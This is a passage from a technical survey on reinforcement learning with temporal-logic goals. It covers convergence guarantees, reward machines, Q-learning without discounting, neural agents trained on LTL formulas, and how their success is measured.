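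Ashok and colleagues reply that a lower bound on p_min is a light assumption in many realistic cases. Chemists usually know bounds on the reaction rates in the systems they model. In PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, the probabilities appear in the model's text, so a user can find the smallest one without listing all the states. Such a user could in principle calculate the answer without learning, but sampling may be the only practical method if the model has billions of states. The designer of a simulator or a communication protocol can often find such a bound too. For example, if a device picks one of 16 waiting times uniformly at random, each has probability 1/16.

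A bound below the true p_min keeps the guarantee valid and only increases the number of samples needed, as do values of T or ℓ that are too high. Halving the bound on p_min roughly doubles the number of tries needed to rule out an exit. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore guess smaller and smaller values of p_min in stages, although the learner never identifies the stage at which the guess became low enough.

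The assumption is harder to defend for a physical robot. Setting p_min to one in a million means assuming that anything that can happen does happen at least once in a million attempts on average. An engineer may be able to justify that for a random number generator, but probably not for a worn gear or a loose cable.

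## Guarantees that hold only in the limit (2024–2026)

A designer who cannot justify a value for p_min, or for any similar number, can still ask that the learner get there in the end. This is an asymptotic guarantee. If π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on are the policies that the learner outputs as training goes on, then with probability 1

V(πₙ) → V*

The guarantee has to hold in every environment, but it doesn't limit how long learning can take. A learner that outputs useless policies for its first billion steps can still meet it.

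The mirrored environments show why a guarantee in the limit is possible where a PAC guarantee is not. A learner that keeps sampling eventually sees an exit if there is one, and if there is none, any policy suffices.

Similar reasoning covers every finite environment. If a learner keeps trying every action in every reachable state, then with probability 1 its list of possible transitions is complete after some finite time, although it never finds out that this has happened. Once the list is complete, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in the value of each Markovian policy of the product, and these errors shrink towards zero. Sudden jumps in value, like the one between a room that never floods and a room that floods once in a thousand steps, come only from transitions missing from the list.

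### Average reward with a machine for each environment

In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm learns LTL in the limit. They also left open whether a translation into average reward could work by building a different reward machine for each set of states and actions. Le, Wagner and colleagues answered yes to both in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024).

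They first show that the machine's memory is necessary. A car can stay at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and its goal is to visit the station exactly once:

¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol)

Suppose the reward depends only on the current move. A car that visits the station once and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves, because both averages equal the reward for staying at home. No such reward can rank the first car above the second, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A reward machine that counts visits can rank them correctly by giving 1 per step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

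Le and colleagues begin the general construction with the case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Giving a reward of 1 at every step inside an end component where the agent can satisfy the formula fails if the agent can also stay in that component without satisfying it. Suppose the charging robot can wait in the workshop as well as try to dock. The workshop and charger still form an end component in which the robot can satisfy G F a, but a robot that waits in the workshop forever would earn the full reward without charging.

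The fix is to use only components with exactly one permitted action per state. For the robot, this means docking in the workshop and returning from the charger. An agent that keeps to these actions has no choices, so it visits every state of the component infinitely often. Le and colleagues prove that every end component in which the formula can hold contains a component of this kind. They design the machine so that only trajectories that eventually commit to such a component get an average reward of 1.

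Their full theorem does not require the list of transitions, and the machine still has finitely many states. (An environment has finitely many transitions, so a finite machine has room to record which ones have occurred.)

Average reward has no PAC algorithm either, so the translation doesn't get around the 2021 theorem. Le and colleagues learn the average-reward policy by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. This works because every finite environment has a discount factor above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also optimal for the average, a result that goes back to David Blackwell.

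The earlier choice between a coin flip and a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the target with probability q per step, shows where the threshold can lie. The discounted sum favours waiting, the right choice for F target, only if

γ > 1/(1 + q)

This is about 0.952 for q = 0.05 and about 0.9999 for q = 0.0001. If the k-th discount factor in the sequence were 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, the learner would pass the threshold at k = 5 in the first case and at k = 14 in the second. It eventually passes every threshold, but q is unknown, so the learner can't determine when. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the discount factors are unrelated to the environment's structure and don't indicate when good policies appear. They also point out that the method has no implementation.

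### A sequence of learnable goals

Yang takes a similar approach but changes the goal at each step instead of the discount factor. An objective κ is limit PAC-learnable if there are PAC-learnable objectives κ₁, κ₂, … such that, for every policy in some fixed finite set and every ε > 0, the probability that κₙ(w) and κ(w) differ by more than ε goes to 0 as n grows. The learner finds a near-optimal policy for κ₁, then for κ₂, and so on. From some finite but unknown n onwards, these policies are also near-optimal for κ among the policies in the set.

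For ¬water U goal, the sequence is simply the same formula with a deadline of n steps. One limit of this kind is enough for every formula up to the obligation class. It also covers some goals that LTL cannot express, such as reaching the flag dry and then retracing one's steps. (The text of Yang's chapter calls this goal o5. In the thesis's own table it is o4, and o5 is a version with a thirty-step limit, which is PAC-learnable in the ordinary sense.)

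For G F a, a single deadline does not work, because the verdict on a finite trace depends only on the last step. If a server runs a check at every third step, the verdict after n steps is "true" for every third n and "false" for the rest, so it never settles. Yang therefore uses two cut-offs. Let κ(n₁, n₂) be 1 if, for each of the first n₁ steps, a holds at that step or at some later step among the first n₂. Then G F a is the nested limit

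lim (n₁ → ∞) lim (n₂ → ∞) κ(n₁, n₂)

where n₂ goes to infinity first.

A learner needs a single sequence of goals, so it has to raise both numbers together. Yang proves that this works if n₂/n₁ grows without limit, for example with n₁ = n and n₂ = n². The latest of the n₁ starting steps is the hardest to satisfy, so κ(n₁, n₂) is 1 exactly when a holds somewhere between the n₁-th step and the n₂-th. Suppose a keeps recurring and the expected wait for it is never more than M steps. By Markov's inequality, the chance of seeing no a in that window is at most M/(n₂ − n₁). For M = 1,000, n₁ = 200 and n₂ = 40,000, this bound is about 2.5 per cent. If a stops for good at some step, κ becomes 0 once n₁ has passed that step. Yang's condition is stronger than necessary for this formula, because it would be enough for the gap n₂ − n₁ to grow without limit.

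The restriction to a finite set of policies is important. If G ¬water is given a deadline of n steps, a policy that stays dry for n steps and then walks into the water is optimal for the goal with the deadline but has value 0 for the real one. With unlimited memory, such a policy exists for every n, so a learner that keeps increasing n could still choose a bad policy every time. In a finite set, each policy's score under the deadline converges to its true value, so once n is large enough, no bad policy scores as well as the best one. Yang also assumes that the learner has a PAC algorithm for choosing from the set, which exists when the learner has a generative model.

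### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues work with the environment's own parameters instead of a sequence of rewards or goals. Their algorithm is for reachability and runs in stages. At stage k it sets

p_min = ε = δ = 1/2ᵏ

and then proceeds as if the guess for p_min were correct. It simulates the environment N_k times and adds the results to its earlier data. It merges the end components that pass the test for unseen exits, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success, much as Ashok and colleagues did with a known p_min. The actions with the highest upper bounds make up the policy for that stage.

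The proof that this converges has three steps.

1. The guess is low enough from some stage on. For p_min = 0.001 this is stage 10, since 1/2¹⁰ is about 0.00098. From there on, if N_k is large enough, the policy of stage k is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ for that stage's ε and δ.
2. There are finitely many deterministic Markovian policies, so there is a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, an ε-optimal policy must be exactly optimal.
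3. After that, stage k fails with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the probability that infinitely many stages fail is zero.

For example, if the first two conditions hold by stage 20, the chance of a failure at stage 20 or later is at most 1/2²⁰ + 1/2²¹ + …, or about two in a million.

Palasamudram and colleagues present this as stronger than ordinary convergence, because every policy after some stage is exactly optimal, not just closer to optimal. But the two are equivalent for a learner that outputs only deterministic Markovian policies. Such policies have only finitely many values, so a sequence of those values can converge to V* only if it equals V* from some stage on.

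How late can the decisive stage be? Palasamudram and colleagues prove that the gap is at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|)

where D comes from writing the transition probabilities as fractions. For each action in each state, take the lowest common denominator of the probabilities, and let D be the largest of these. With 10 states, 2 actions and D = 10, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁸, and ε falls below it only at stage 193. The actual gap is often far larger. In the mirrored environments it is 1, whatever p is.

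The number of simulations is a more serious obstacle. The proof allows for a transition that the learner sees only after a series of unlikely moves. The chance of seeing it in one simulation is at least (μp/|A|)^|S|, where p is the current guess and μ is the share of random exploration. Even with fully random exploration, this bound is about 10⁻³³ at stage 10 for |S| = 10 states and |A| = 2 actions. At that probability, the learner would have to run about 10³³ simulations to expect to see the transition once.

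Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k astronomically large. In their experiments, they use a much smaller value that grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered. They also replace the check for whether a simulation is stuck with a rule of thumb. The experiments therefore show how a practical variant of the algorithm behaves, but that variant lacks the guarantee.

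They ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, mostly models of network protocols and distributed algorithms. The policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median benchmark and at stage 7 in Pac-Man, which took the most stages. In the largest benchmark, which has 27,766 states, the learner found an optimal policy after seeing about 4 per cent of the states. At stage 2 the guess for p_min is only 1/4, so the theorem can't explain the early success in any environment where some transitions have a probability below 1/4.

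The value bounds converged much more slowly than the policy. On the dining philosophers, a model of processes that compete for shared resources, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Until then, a user could not have told from the bounds that the policy was already optimal.

### Q-learning without a discount factor

The staged algorithm builds a model of the environment. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, do without one. Their algorithm, Quasar, keeps one estimate Q(s, a) of the probability of success for each action in each state. After a move from s to s′ it updates

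Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in s′ and α is a step size that shrinks as visits accumulate. The value of a target state is fixed at 1 and the value of a dead end at 0. This is ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1.

Undiscounted Q-learning can go wrong in end components, as it did in the charging robot's hall, so Chang and Bansal assume that the only end components are the states where an episode ends. Starting all estimates at 0, as Quasar does, would not remove the problem. With a first step size of 1, one lucky trip to the workshop, the target here, raises the ramp's estimate to 1. If the robot then waits, the estimate for waiting also rises to 1, and it stays there when later trips lower the ramp's estimate.

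Without end components, every policy reaches a target or a dead end with probability 1. Let T(s) be the longest expected time this takes from state s under any policy. Leaving s uses up one step, so for every action a

Σ P(s, a, s′)·T(s′) ≤ T(s) − 1

where the sum is over all next states s′, and T is 0 where an episode ends. Now suppose the error in each state s′ is at most c·T(s′) for some number c. After an exact update, the error at (s, a) is at most c·(T(s) − 1). Relative to T, the largest error has therefore shrunk by at least the factor

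β = 1 − 1/T_max

where T_max is the largest T(s). If T_max is 100 steps, β is 0.99, and the environment itself provides what a discount factor of 0.99 would. The learner does not have to know T.

Real updates use one random successor instead of the exact average. This adds noise with mean zero, which cancels out in the long run if the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... The estimates then converge to the true values with probability 1, and the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate is exactly optimal from some point on.

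Chang and Bansal emphasise that Quasar's memory grows only with |S||A|, while a full model needs |S|²|A| entries. On the largest benchmark, Quasar stores 45,636 estimates and as many counters, while a full model would need more than a billion entries. However, only 137,802 transitions are possible in that benchmark, and a model-based learner needs to store only those that have occurred, so Quasar saves little memory there in practice.

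The order of updates has a much larger effect. In the basic version, information about the target moves back one state per episode. On Firewire, where the target is 76 steps from the start, the estimate for the start state was still 0 after 280 million samples, although the true value is 1 and every episode reached the target. A second version stores each episode and applies its updates from the last step to the first, so one pass carries the information all the way back. It reached the correct value within 215 samples.

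The table shows six of the nine benchmarks, which both papers used. The two counts measure different things. One is how long the staged algorithm took to settle on a policy, and the other is how long Quasar with backward updates took to estimate the optimal value to within 0.01.

| Benchmark | Best success probability | Samples until the policy settles (Palasamudram and colleagues) | Samples until the value is accurate (Chang and Bansal) |
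|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin 3 | 1 | 453,868 | 7 |
| Consensus 2 | 1 | 397,467 | 100 |
| Firewire | 1 | 3,377,329 | 215 |
| Zeroconf | 0.00002 | 11,732 | 1 |
| Pac-Man | 0.55 | 9,950,147 | about 10,000 |
| CSMA | 0.5 | 569,282,328 | about 10 million |

Chang and Bansal's own comparison is less favourable to the staged algorithm. They report that its error stayed below 0.01 on only two of the nine benchmarks within 36 hours. However, they used the midpoint of its two bounds as the estimate, and the bounds converge long after the policy does.

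Most of the benchmarks are also poor tests of whether a learner can choose well. Chang and Bansal explain the extremely fast results with a theorem about environments where episodes can end only at a target. One successful episode then sets every estimate along its path to 1, which is correct in these environments, but the same update would also give 1 after one lucky episode if the true value were 0.01. Without end components every episode ends, so every policy in such an environment succeeds with probability 1. If this describes the six benchmarks with a best probability of 1, as the explanation implies, no policy for them was wrong. On Zeroconf, the starting estimate of 0 was already within 0.01 of the answer. Quasar still needed far fewer samples on the remaining two benchmarks, Pac-Man and CSMA.

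### From reachability back to LTL

Both papers claim that a learner for reachability immediately gives a learner for all of LTL. They rely on the two-step method of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, whose first step finds the target set from the list of possible transitions. A learner has no such list, so it has to learn the target set as well as how to reach it.

The learner can wrongly exclude a state from the target set or wrongly include one. It excludes the charging robot's workshop until it has seen one successful docking. In the earlier example with two options for G F a, it includes the second option's state until it has seen a fall into the dead end.

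With enough sampling, both mistakes disappear after finite time. But the staged algorithm ends each simulation as soon as it reaches a target. If it treated the state with the hidden risk as a target, it would never stay there long enough to see a fall, and the mistake would be permanent. An LTL learner built this way has to keep exploring inside the regions it currently counts as targets and recompute the target set whenever it observes a new transition. With these changes the claim is plausible, because the target set stops changing once the list of transitions is complete.

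The lottery of Hahn and colleagues avoids the problem of the unknown target, since the learner only has to reach the added state t. But any fixed value of the parameter ζ is too low for some environments. For the learner to converge to the right policy in every environment, ζ has to approach 1 during training, as the discount factors of Le and colleagues do.

Quasar needs another step before it can handle LTL. An agent that satisfies a formula such as G F a stays in an end component forever, so the product generally contains end components. Chang and Bansal note that merging each one into a single state removes them, and they did this in advance for the three benchmarks that had any. Merging requires the list of possible transitions, which a model-free learner does not keep. Chang and Bansal describe handling environments with end components as the most pressing next step.

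### No signal on arrival

None of these methods tells the learner when it has arrived, and without prior knowledge no method can, as the mirrored environments showed.

The programs do stop, but for other reasons. The staged algorithm's implementation ends when a round narrows the bounds by no more than a set threshold. Quasar's pseudocode ends training after any episode in which no estimate changes by more than a threshold η. Taken literally, this rule would end training after the first episode if that episode misses the target, because all estimates start at 0 and none would change. Later in training, a step size of 1/n makes the changes small whether or not the estimates are right. In their experiments, Chang and Bansal instead stopped Quasar when its estimates had stayed close to the true values, which they had computed beforehand.

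Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, do offer a way to decide when to stop. They measure regret, the total shortfall over K training episodes:

R(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K))

An algorithm is regret-free if R(K)/K goes to 0 as K grows, where R(K) is its total regret over K episodes. Majumdar and colleagues give a regret-free algorithm for goals of the form ¬bad U goal, with regret that grows at most in proportion to √K, ignoring other factors. In each episode, the algorithm computes an interval for every transition probability, follows the best policy under the most optimistic values in those intervals, and resets the environment if the episode passes a deadline. The deadlines vary between episodes so that the number of episodes that overrun grows more slowly than K. Each episode adds at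 most 1 to the regret, so the total regret from these episodes also grows more slowly than K. The choice of deadlines ensures the same for the episodes that finish in time, so R(K) grows more slowly than K.

A small average regret is useful even if we can't tell which policy is good, because picking one of the K policies at random loses R(K)/K on average. Majumdar and colleagues therefore propose stopping once their bound on the average regret, which holds with confidence 1 − δ, is small enough.

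This does not contradict the 2021 theorem, because their method for LTL needs a positive lower bound on p_min. It uses the bound to learn which transitions are possible, then reduces the formula to a goal of the form ¬bad U goal. Their formal problem statement for those simpler goals also includes such a bound as an input.

An algorithm with low regret can also keep producing bad policies forever, as Palasamudram and colleagues point out. If V* is 1 and the policy has value 0 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on but is optimal in all others, the total regret after a million episodes is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode on average. This average keeps falling even though policies with value 0 keep occurring.

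The staged algorithm only postpones the choice of p_min. Stopping after stage 20 gives a finite-sample guarantee only for environments where p_min is at least about one in a million, and only if the learner has run the enormous number of simulations that the proof requires.

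## Neural-network agents trained on temporal formulas (2021–2026)

The guarantees described so far are for environments with finitely many states, where a learner can keep a separate count or estimate for every state and action. That doesn't work for a robot whose position and velocity vary continuously, because it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. By 2020, researchers had therefore begun training neural networks on temporal formulas. A network can estimate values for new states from the states it was trained on. It can also take the formula as an input, so one network can carry out many tasks, including some it wasn't trained on. No PAC or asymptotic guarantee covers these agents as researchers test them, so the evidence for them is experimental. The 2021 impossibility theorem still applies to them, since it covers every learning algorithm.

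### Rewriting the formula after every step

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, gave the network the formula itself. After every step, a program replaces the formula with whatever remains to be done, a procedure called progression. For "until", the rule is

prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

where prog(a) is "true" if a holds now and "false" otherwise. The formula ¬water U goal stays the same on a dry tile, becomes true at the flag and becomes false in water. A graph neural network, which operates on points and the links between them, reads the formula's syntax tree and turns it into a list of numbers. The rest of the network combines these numbers with what the agent observes and picks an action. The agent earns 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, and either event ends the episode.

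This reward suits only some formulas. When the robot reaches the flag without touching water, F goal ∧ G ¬water turns into G ¬water, which can become false but never true. The robot can then lose a point but never earn one, so standing still on the first tile is an optimal policy. The formula G F a never becomes true or false, and Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge that the agent gets no meaningful signal from it.

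Even for ¬water U goal, the penalty can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the best route reaches the flag 40 per cent of the time and ends in water 60 per cent of the time. Taking it earns −0.2 on average, while waiting for the episode to time out earns 0. The agent earns more by waiting, although waiting never satisfies the formula.

They tested the method in two environments that later papers reused. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid with twelve letters, each on two squares, and a time limit of 75 steps. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives among coloured zones for up to 1,000 steps. On LetterWorld tasks that required reaching letters in order while avoiding others, the best-prepared agent earned an average reward of 0.97 for formulas of the kind it had trained on, which means it succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. It scored 0.99 on formulas up to twice as deep, but only 0.64 when it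 had to complete up to three sequences instead of two. A network that received the original formula without progression scored 0.32, −0.03 and −0.35 on the same three tests.

Another test used sequences of up to fifteen letters, while training sequences had at most five. The agent's average undiscounted return was 0.98, but its discounted return was only 0.0088, because a discount factor of 0.94 per step reduces a reward that arrives after dozens of steps to almost nothing. An agent trained on such long tasks would get very little signal, which is one reason to train on short formulas and test on long ones.

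### Choosing a path through the automaton

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, extended this approach to all of LTL by giving the network a plan taken from a limit-deterministic automaton, the type in which the agent itself makes the automaton's guesses. The agent works as follows:

1. A search program lists every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
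2. The program turns each path into a sequence of pairs (A⁺, A⁻). The labels in A⁺ move the automaton to the next state on the path, and those in A⁻ would move it somewhere else. If the path loops forever, the program cuts the sequence off after a fixed number of loops.
3. The network estimates the value of each sequence from the agent's current position, and the agent follows the one with the highest value.
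4. When the automaton changes state, the agent chooses again.

The agent trains on random sequences of this kind instead of formulas, starting with single targets. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a label in A⁻, which ends the episode.

For ¬water U goal, the sequence has one pair, with the flag to reach and water to avoid. For (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue, one sequence goes through green and another through yellow, and both prohibit blue. If the way to green passes close to a blue zone, the sequence through yellow has the higher estimated value, so the agent heads for yellow. The prohibition thus affects the choice of subgoal as well as the route. But the network has only learned to expect a penalty for entering a blue zone, and nothing prevents the agent from entering one.

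The experiments used sixteen tasks that an agent can complete in finite time, set in LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a third environment, FlatWorld. Jackermeier and Abate trained each agent five times and tested each trained version in 500 episodes. DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the task. LTL2Action succeeded in 7 to 100 per cent, and GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that chains policies for single subgoals, in 0 to 100 per cent. DeepLTL had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on every task.

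Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they want agents that finish quickly, and they say that the result need not maximise the satisfaction probability. As with discounted LTL, a faster but less reliable route can score higher. With the discount factor of 0.94 that LTL2Action uses for LetterWorld, a route that works 80 per cent of the time scores higher than one that always works but takes at least four steps longer. With the 0.998 it uses for ZoneEnv, the reliable route would have to be at least 112 steps longer to score lower.

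### Formulas with large automata

Listing every path becomes impossible for large automata. If every state has a transition to every other, an automaton with ten states has nearly ten million paths. SemLTL, the method in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026), therefore builds only the automaton states that the agent reaches. It labels each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied, as in LTL2Action. Progression never changes a formula such as G F r, so the label has a second part for recurring goals, here F r. When F r becomes true, the automaton records an accepting visit and the second part starts again.

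The network reads a list of numbers computed from these labels. One of them, which Abate and colleagues call trueness, is the share of true-or-false combinations of a formula's temporal parts that make the formula true, with each part treated as an independent variable. F r ∧ F G y has two parts, and one combination in four makes it true, so its trueness is 0.25. After the agent sees r, F G y remains, with a trueness of 0.5. For each possible label, the network receives the change in trueness that the label would cause, which is +0.25 for r in this example. Prohibitions produce negative numbers. For G y, a step without y makes the formula false and changes its trueness by −0.5.

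Trueness accounts for only the next label. In one test, the agent has to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Both rooms contain a parcel but only one has the right tool, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the agent from going back. An agent that considers only the parcel picks the right room half the time. SemLTL also succeeded half the time. It learned the best policy after Abate and colleagues added numbers that indicate which propositions will matter after the next one. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Zijian Guo and colleagues, 2025) also splits a formula into subtasks and completes them in turn. Abate and colleagues say this design can lead to this kind of short-sightedness.

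The table gives success rates for tasks where the agent can choose among several sequences of targets, each with something to avoid on the way.

| Environment and tasks | Automaton states, on average | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, 3 sequences of 3 targets | 233 | 0.57 | No action within 600 seconds | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, 6 sequences of 4 targets | 1,072 | 0.12 | No action within 600 seconds | 0.91 |
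| ZoneEnv, 3 sequences of 3 targets | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, 8 sequences of 4 targets | 1,162 | 0.39 | No action within 600 seconds | 0.79 |

In the second row, SemLTL built an average of fewer than seven of the 1,072 states per episode. It also handled longer formulas than it had seen in training, which in LetterWorld used sequences of at most three targets. When DeepLTL could finish its search, it matched or slightly outperformed SemLTL on such tasks.

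SemLTL can be misled by branches that no trajectory can satisfy. The formula F r ∧ G ¬r is a contradiction, but its trueness is 0.25, the same as for F r ∧ F G y. Abate and colleagues accept this error because they expect trueness to work well on formulas people write in practice.

Only experiments have shown that a single network can carry out thousands of formulas that were absent from training, in new layouts. None of the theorems in the earlier sections concerns such formulas.

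### Filtering out unsafe actions

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) treats "always avoid" as a restriction on the actions the agent may choose. Its method, ACQL, learns one formula at a time and needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it can handle G F a but not F G a.

1. The program finds the automaton's dead ends, from which it can never accept. In each remaining state, the labels that lead to a dead end are forbidden, and the other labels that change the state supply the subgoals.
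2. At every step, a number c measures safety. It is positive while the agent respects the current prohibition and negative when it does not.
3. One network, Q_c, predicts the lowest value of c from now on if the agent takes a given action. Another, Q_r, predicts the discounted reward.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_r among those for which Q_c is above 0.

To train Q_c, the program moves its prediction towards

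γ_c·min(c, Q_c at the next step) + (1 − γ_c)·c

and raises γ_c towards 1 during training. At γ_c = 0 only the present counts, and at γ_c = 1 the whole future does.

One of the test tasks, F g ∧ G ¬o, has the same form as the flag-and-water goal. Manganaris and colleagues trained each simulated robot five times and, after each training run, tested it in sixteen episodes of 1,000 steps. An episode counted as a success only if the robot satisfied the task for all 1,000 steps.

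| Robot | ACQL | Penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step | Episode ends when the robot is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

The two comparison methods, the Logical Options Framework and a reward machine with shaped rewards, differ from ACQL in other ways, so changing ACQL itself is a more direct test. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest future value of c with a discounted sum of violations, average success on tasks with prohibitions fell from 75 to 5 per cent. Much of ACQL's success also depends on relabelling failed attempts as if the place the robot reached had been its target. Without relabelling, average success fell from 92 to 13 per cent.

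The filter can allow violations even if Q_c is exactly right, because it restricts only the expected minimum of c. Suppose an action leads to a minimum of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The expected minimum is 0.2, so the filter allows the action, although it ends in a violation 40 per cent of the time. Manganaris and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge in the limit, but only for finite environments, so the proof does not cover their robots, which move in continuous space.

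On another task, the point mass had an average success rate of 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 54.8 over the five trainings. These figures are possible only if three trainings produced policies that always succeeded and two produced policies that always failed. The average alone would not distinguish this from five policies that each succeeded 60 per cent of the time. In terms of the PAC guarantee, the problem is δ, the chance that training goes wrong, because each successful policy succeeded in every test run.

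The 100 per cent in the table comes from 80 episodes, or 80,000 steps. If the robot's true risk were one violation in 100,000 steps, a test of this length would find no violations 45 per cent of the time. Yet the robot's probability of satisfying G ¬o would be zero. The 2021 theorem implies that longer tests only reduce the size of the risk that can go unnoticed, unless the tester knows something like p_min. But no one could have predicted from the theorem that ACQL would do so much better than the two alternatives.

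### Following the slope of the reward

An agent that never happens to satisfy a formula gets no reward to learn from. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, address this with a simulator that also calculates how a small change in each action would alter the outcome. A true-or-false label gives such a calculation nothing to work with, because a car just outside a parking bay is as unsuccessful as one a kilometre away. They therefore replace each label with a probability. If a proposition is true when g(s) > 0, its probability in state s is

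1/(1 + e^(−g(s)))

The automaton's state then becomes a list of probabilities, one for each state it might be in. The reward comes from the earlier two-discount scheme and now changes smoothly with the actions.

In their parking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s must choose a constant braking rate. Parking bays lie 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 40 metres ahead, with grass between them, and the goal is F G park ∧ G ¬grass. At a braking rate of b m/s², the car stops after 50/b metres. Only rates between 2.5 and 5 satisfy the formula, because the car can't reach the second bay without crossing the grass. With the smooth reward, a car that brakes too gently gets at least a slight signal to brake harder.

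Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a cart with a pole and on three robots with legs. The cart had to keep its speed below a limit, return to the middle of the track infinitely often, and move the tip of the pole to two heights in order. Two learners that used the simulator's gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. SAC, a standard algorithm that does not use them, had learned nothing useful after 100 million. With ordinary labels, the gradient-based learners mostly did worse than the standard algorithms, so the smooth labels were essential to the improvement.

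The smooth reward is an approximation. Bozkurt and colleagues bound its distance from the exact reward by

1/(1 + (1 − β)/ρ)

where β is the discount factor at accepting states and ρ is the probability that the soft labels get every proposition wrong. For ρ = 0.001, the bound is 0.09 at β = 0.99 but 0.91 at β = 0.9999. The exact reward matches the satisfaction probability only as β approaches 1, so making the reward more faithful to the formula weakens the guarantee for the smooth version unless the labels become sharper too.

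### Scoring an endless goal in a finite episode

For goals such as G F a, Jackermeier and Abate report the average number of accepting visits per episode. On one LetterWorld task, DeepLTL made 17.8 visits and GCRL-LTL 6.7. Abate and colleagues use the same score, with test episodes of 75 steps in LetterWorld and 5,000 in ZoneEnv. If N is the number of visits in an episode, its average is

Pr(N ≥ 1) + Pr(N ≥ 2) + Pr(N ≥ 3) + …

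Each term is the probability of making at least a given number of visits before the time limit. Whether this happens is known by the end of the episode, so the score is a sum of satisfaction probabilities of finitary goals.

This total can rank policies in the wrong order. In Hahn and colleagues' 2018 example, one policy is certain to visit a every ten steps and makes about 7 visits in 75 steps. Another visits a at every step in half of its runs and never in the rest, so it averages 37.5 visits, although it is only half as likely to satisfy G F a. A policy that is certain to visit a every hundred steps could score 0 over the same 75 steps.

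The score still indicates competence. These policies have no clock, so an agent that has completed seventeen loops will probably complete another. This inference is weaker when the task also prohibits something. If each loop carries a 1 per cent risk of entering a forbidden zone, the agent completes seventeen loops safely 84 per cent of the time, but its probability of staying safe forever is zero.

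For F G a, the automaton accepts at every step after the agent has committed to staying at a, for as long as it stays. On ZoneEnv tasks that required visiting five zones in order and finally remaining in one, SemLTL averaged 2,503 accepting visits in 5,000 steps and DeepLTL averaged 914. An average of about 2,500 could result from several patterns of behavior with different satisfaction probabilities. If the pattern continued forever, the probability would be 1 if the agent settled halfway through every episode, 0.5 if it settled almost at once in half of them and never in the rest, and possibly 0 if it settled early but left after 2,500 steps.

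Manganaris and colleagues' endless task is to alternate between two places forever and never enter a forbidden region, but they count an episode as a success if the robot completes at least one full loop in 1,000 steps without a violation. This criterion is a finitary goal with a horizon of about 1,000 steps. The success rates were 62.5 per cent for the point mass, 82.5 for the quadcopter and 77.5 for the ant. The ant averaged only 0.9 accepting steps per episode, so most of its successes were probably a single loop.

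Bozkurt and colleagues report discounted returns, which they describe as proxies for satisfaction probability. In the two-discount scheme, with a factor of 0.99 at accepting states and almost no discounting elsewhere, a return of 0.8 could come from an agent that satisfies the formula in 80 per cent of runs or from one that makes about 160 accepting visits in every run and then no more.

For simpler goals, a time limit biases the measured success rate in a known direction. A success at ¬water U goal within 75 steps is final, but an agent that runs out of time might still have succeeded later, so the success rate underestimates the satisfaction probability. For G ¬water, the success rate overestimates it, because a violation is final but an agent that has avoided water so far might still enter it later. For G F a and F G a, the bias can go in either direction, because no finite episode confirms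 or refutes either formula.

A designer can also write the time limit into the goal. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) trains agents on formulas in a logic whose operators can carry limits in real time, such as "within 15 seconds". The paper's automaton measures these limits with clocks, so it doesn't need a separate state for every step of the countdown. An operator's time interval can still be infinite, so some formulas in this logic have no deadline.

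### Changing a formula that an agent cannot learn

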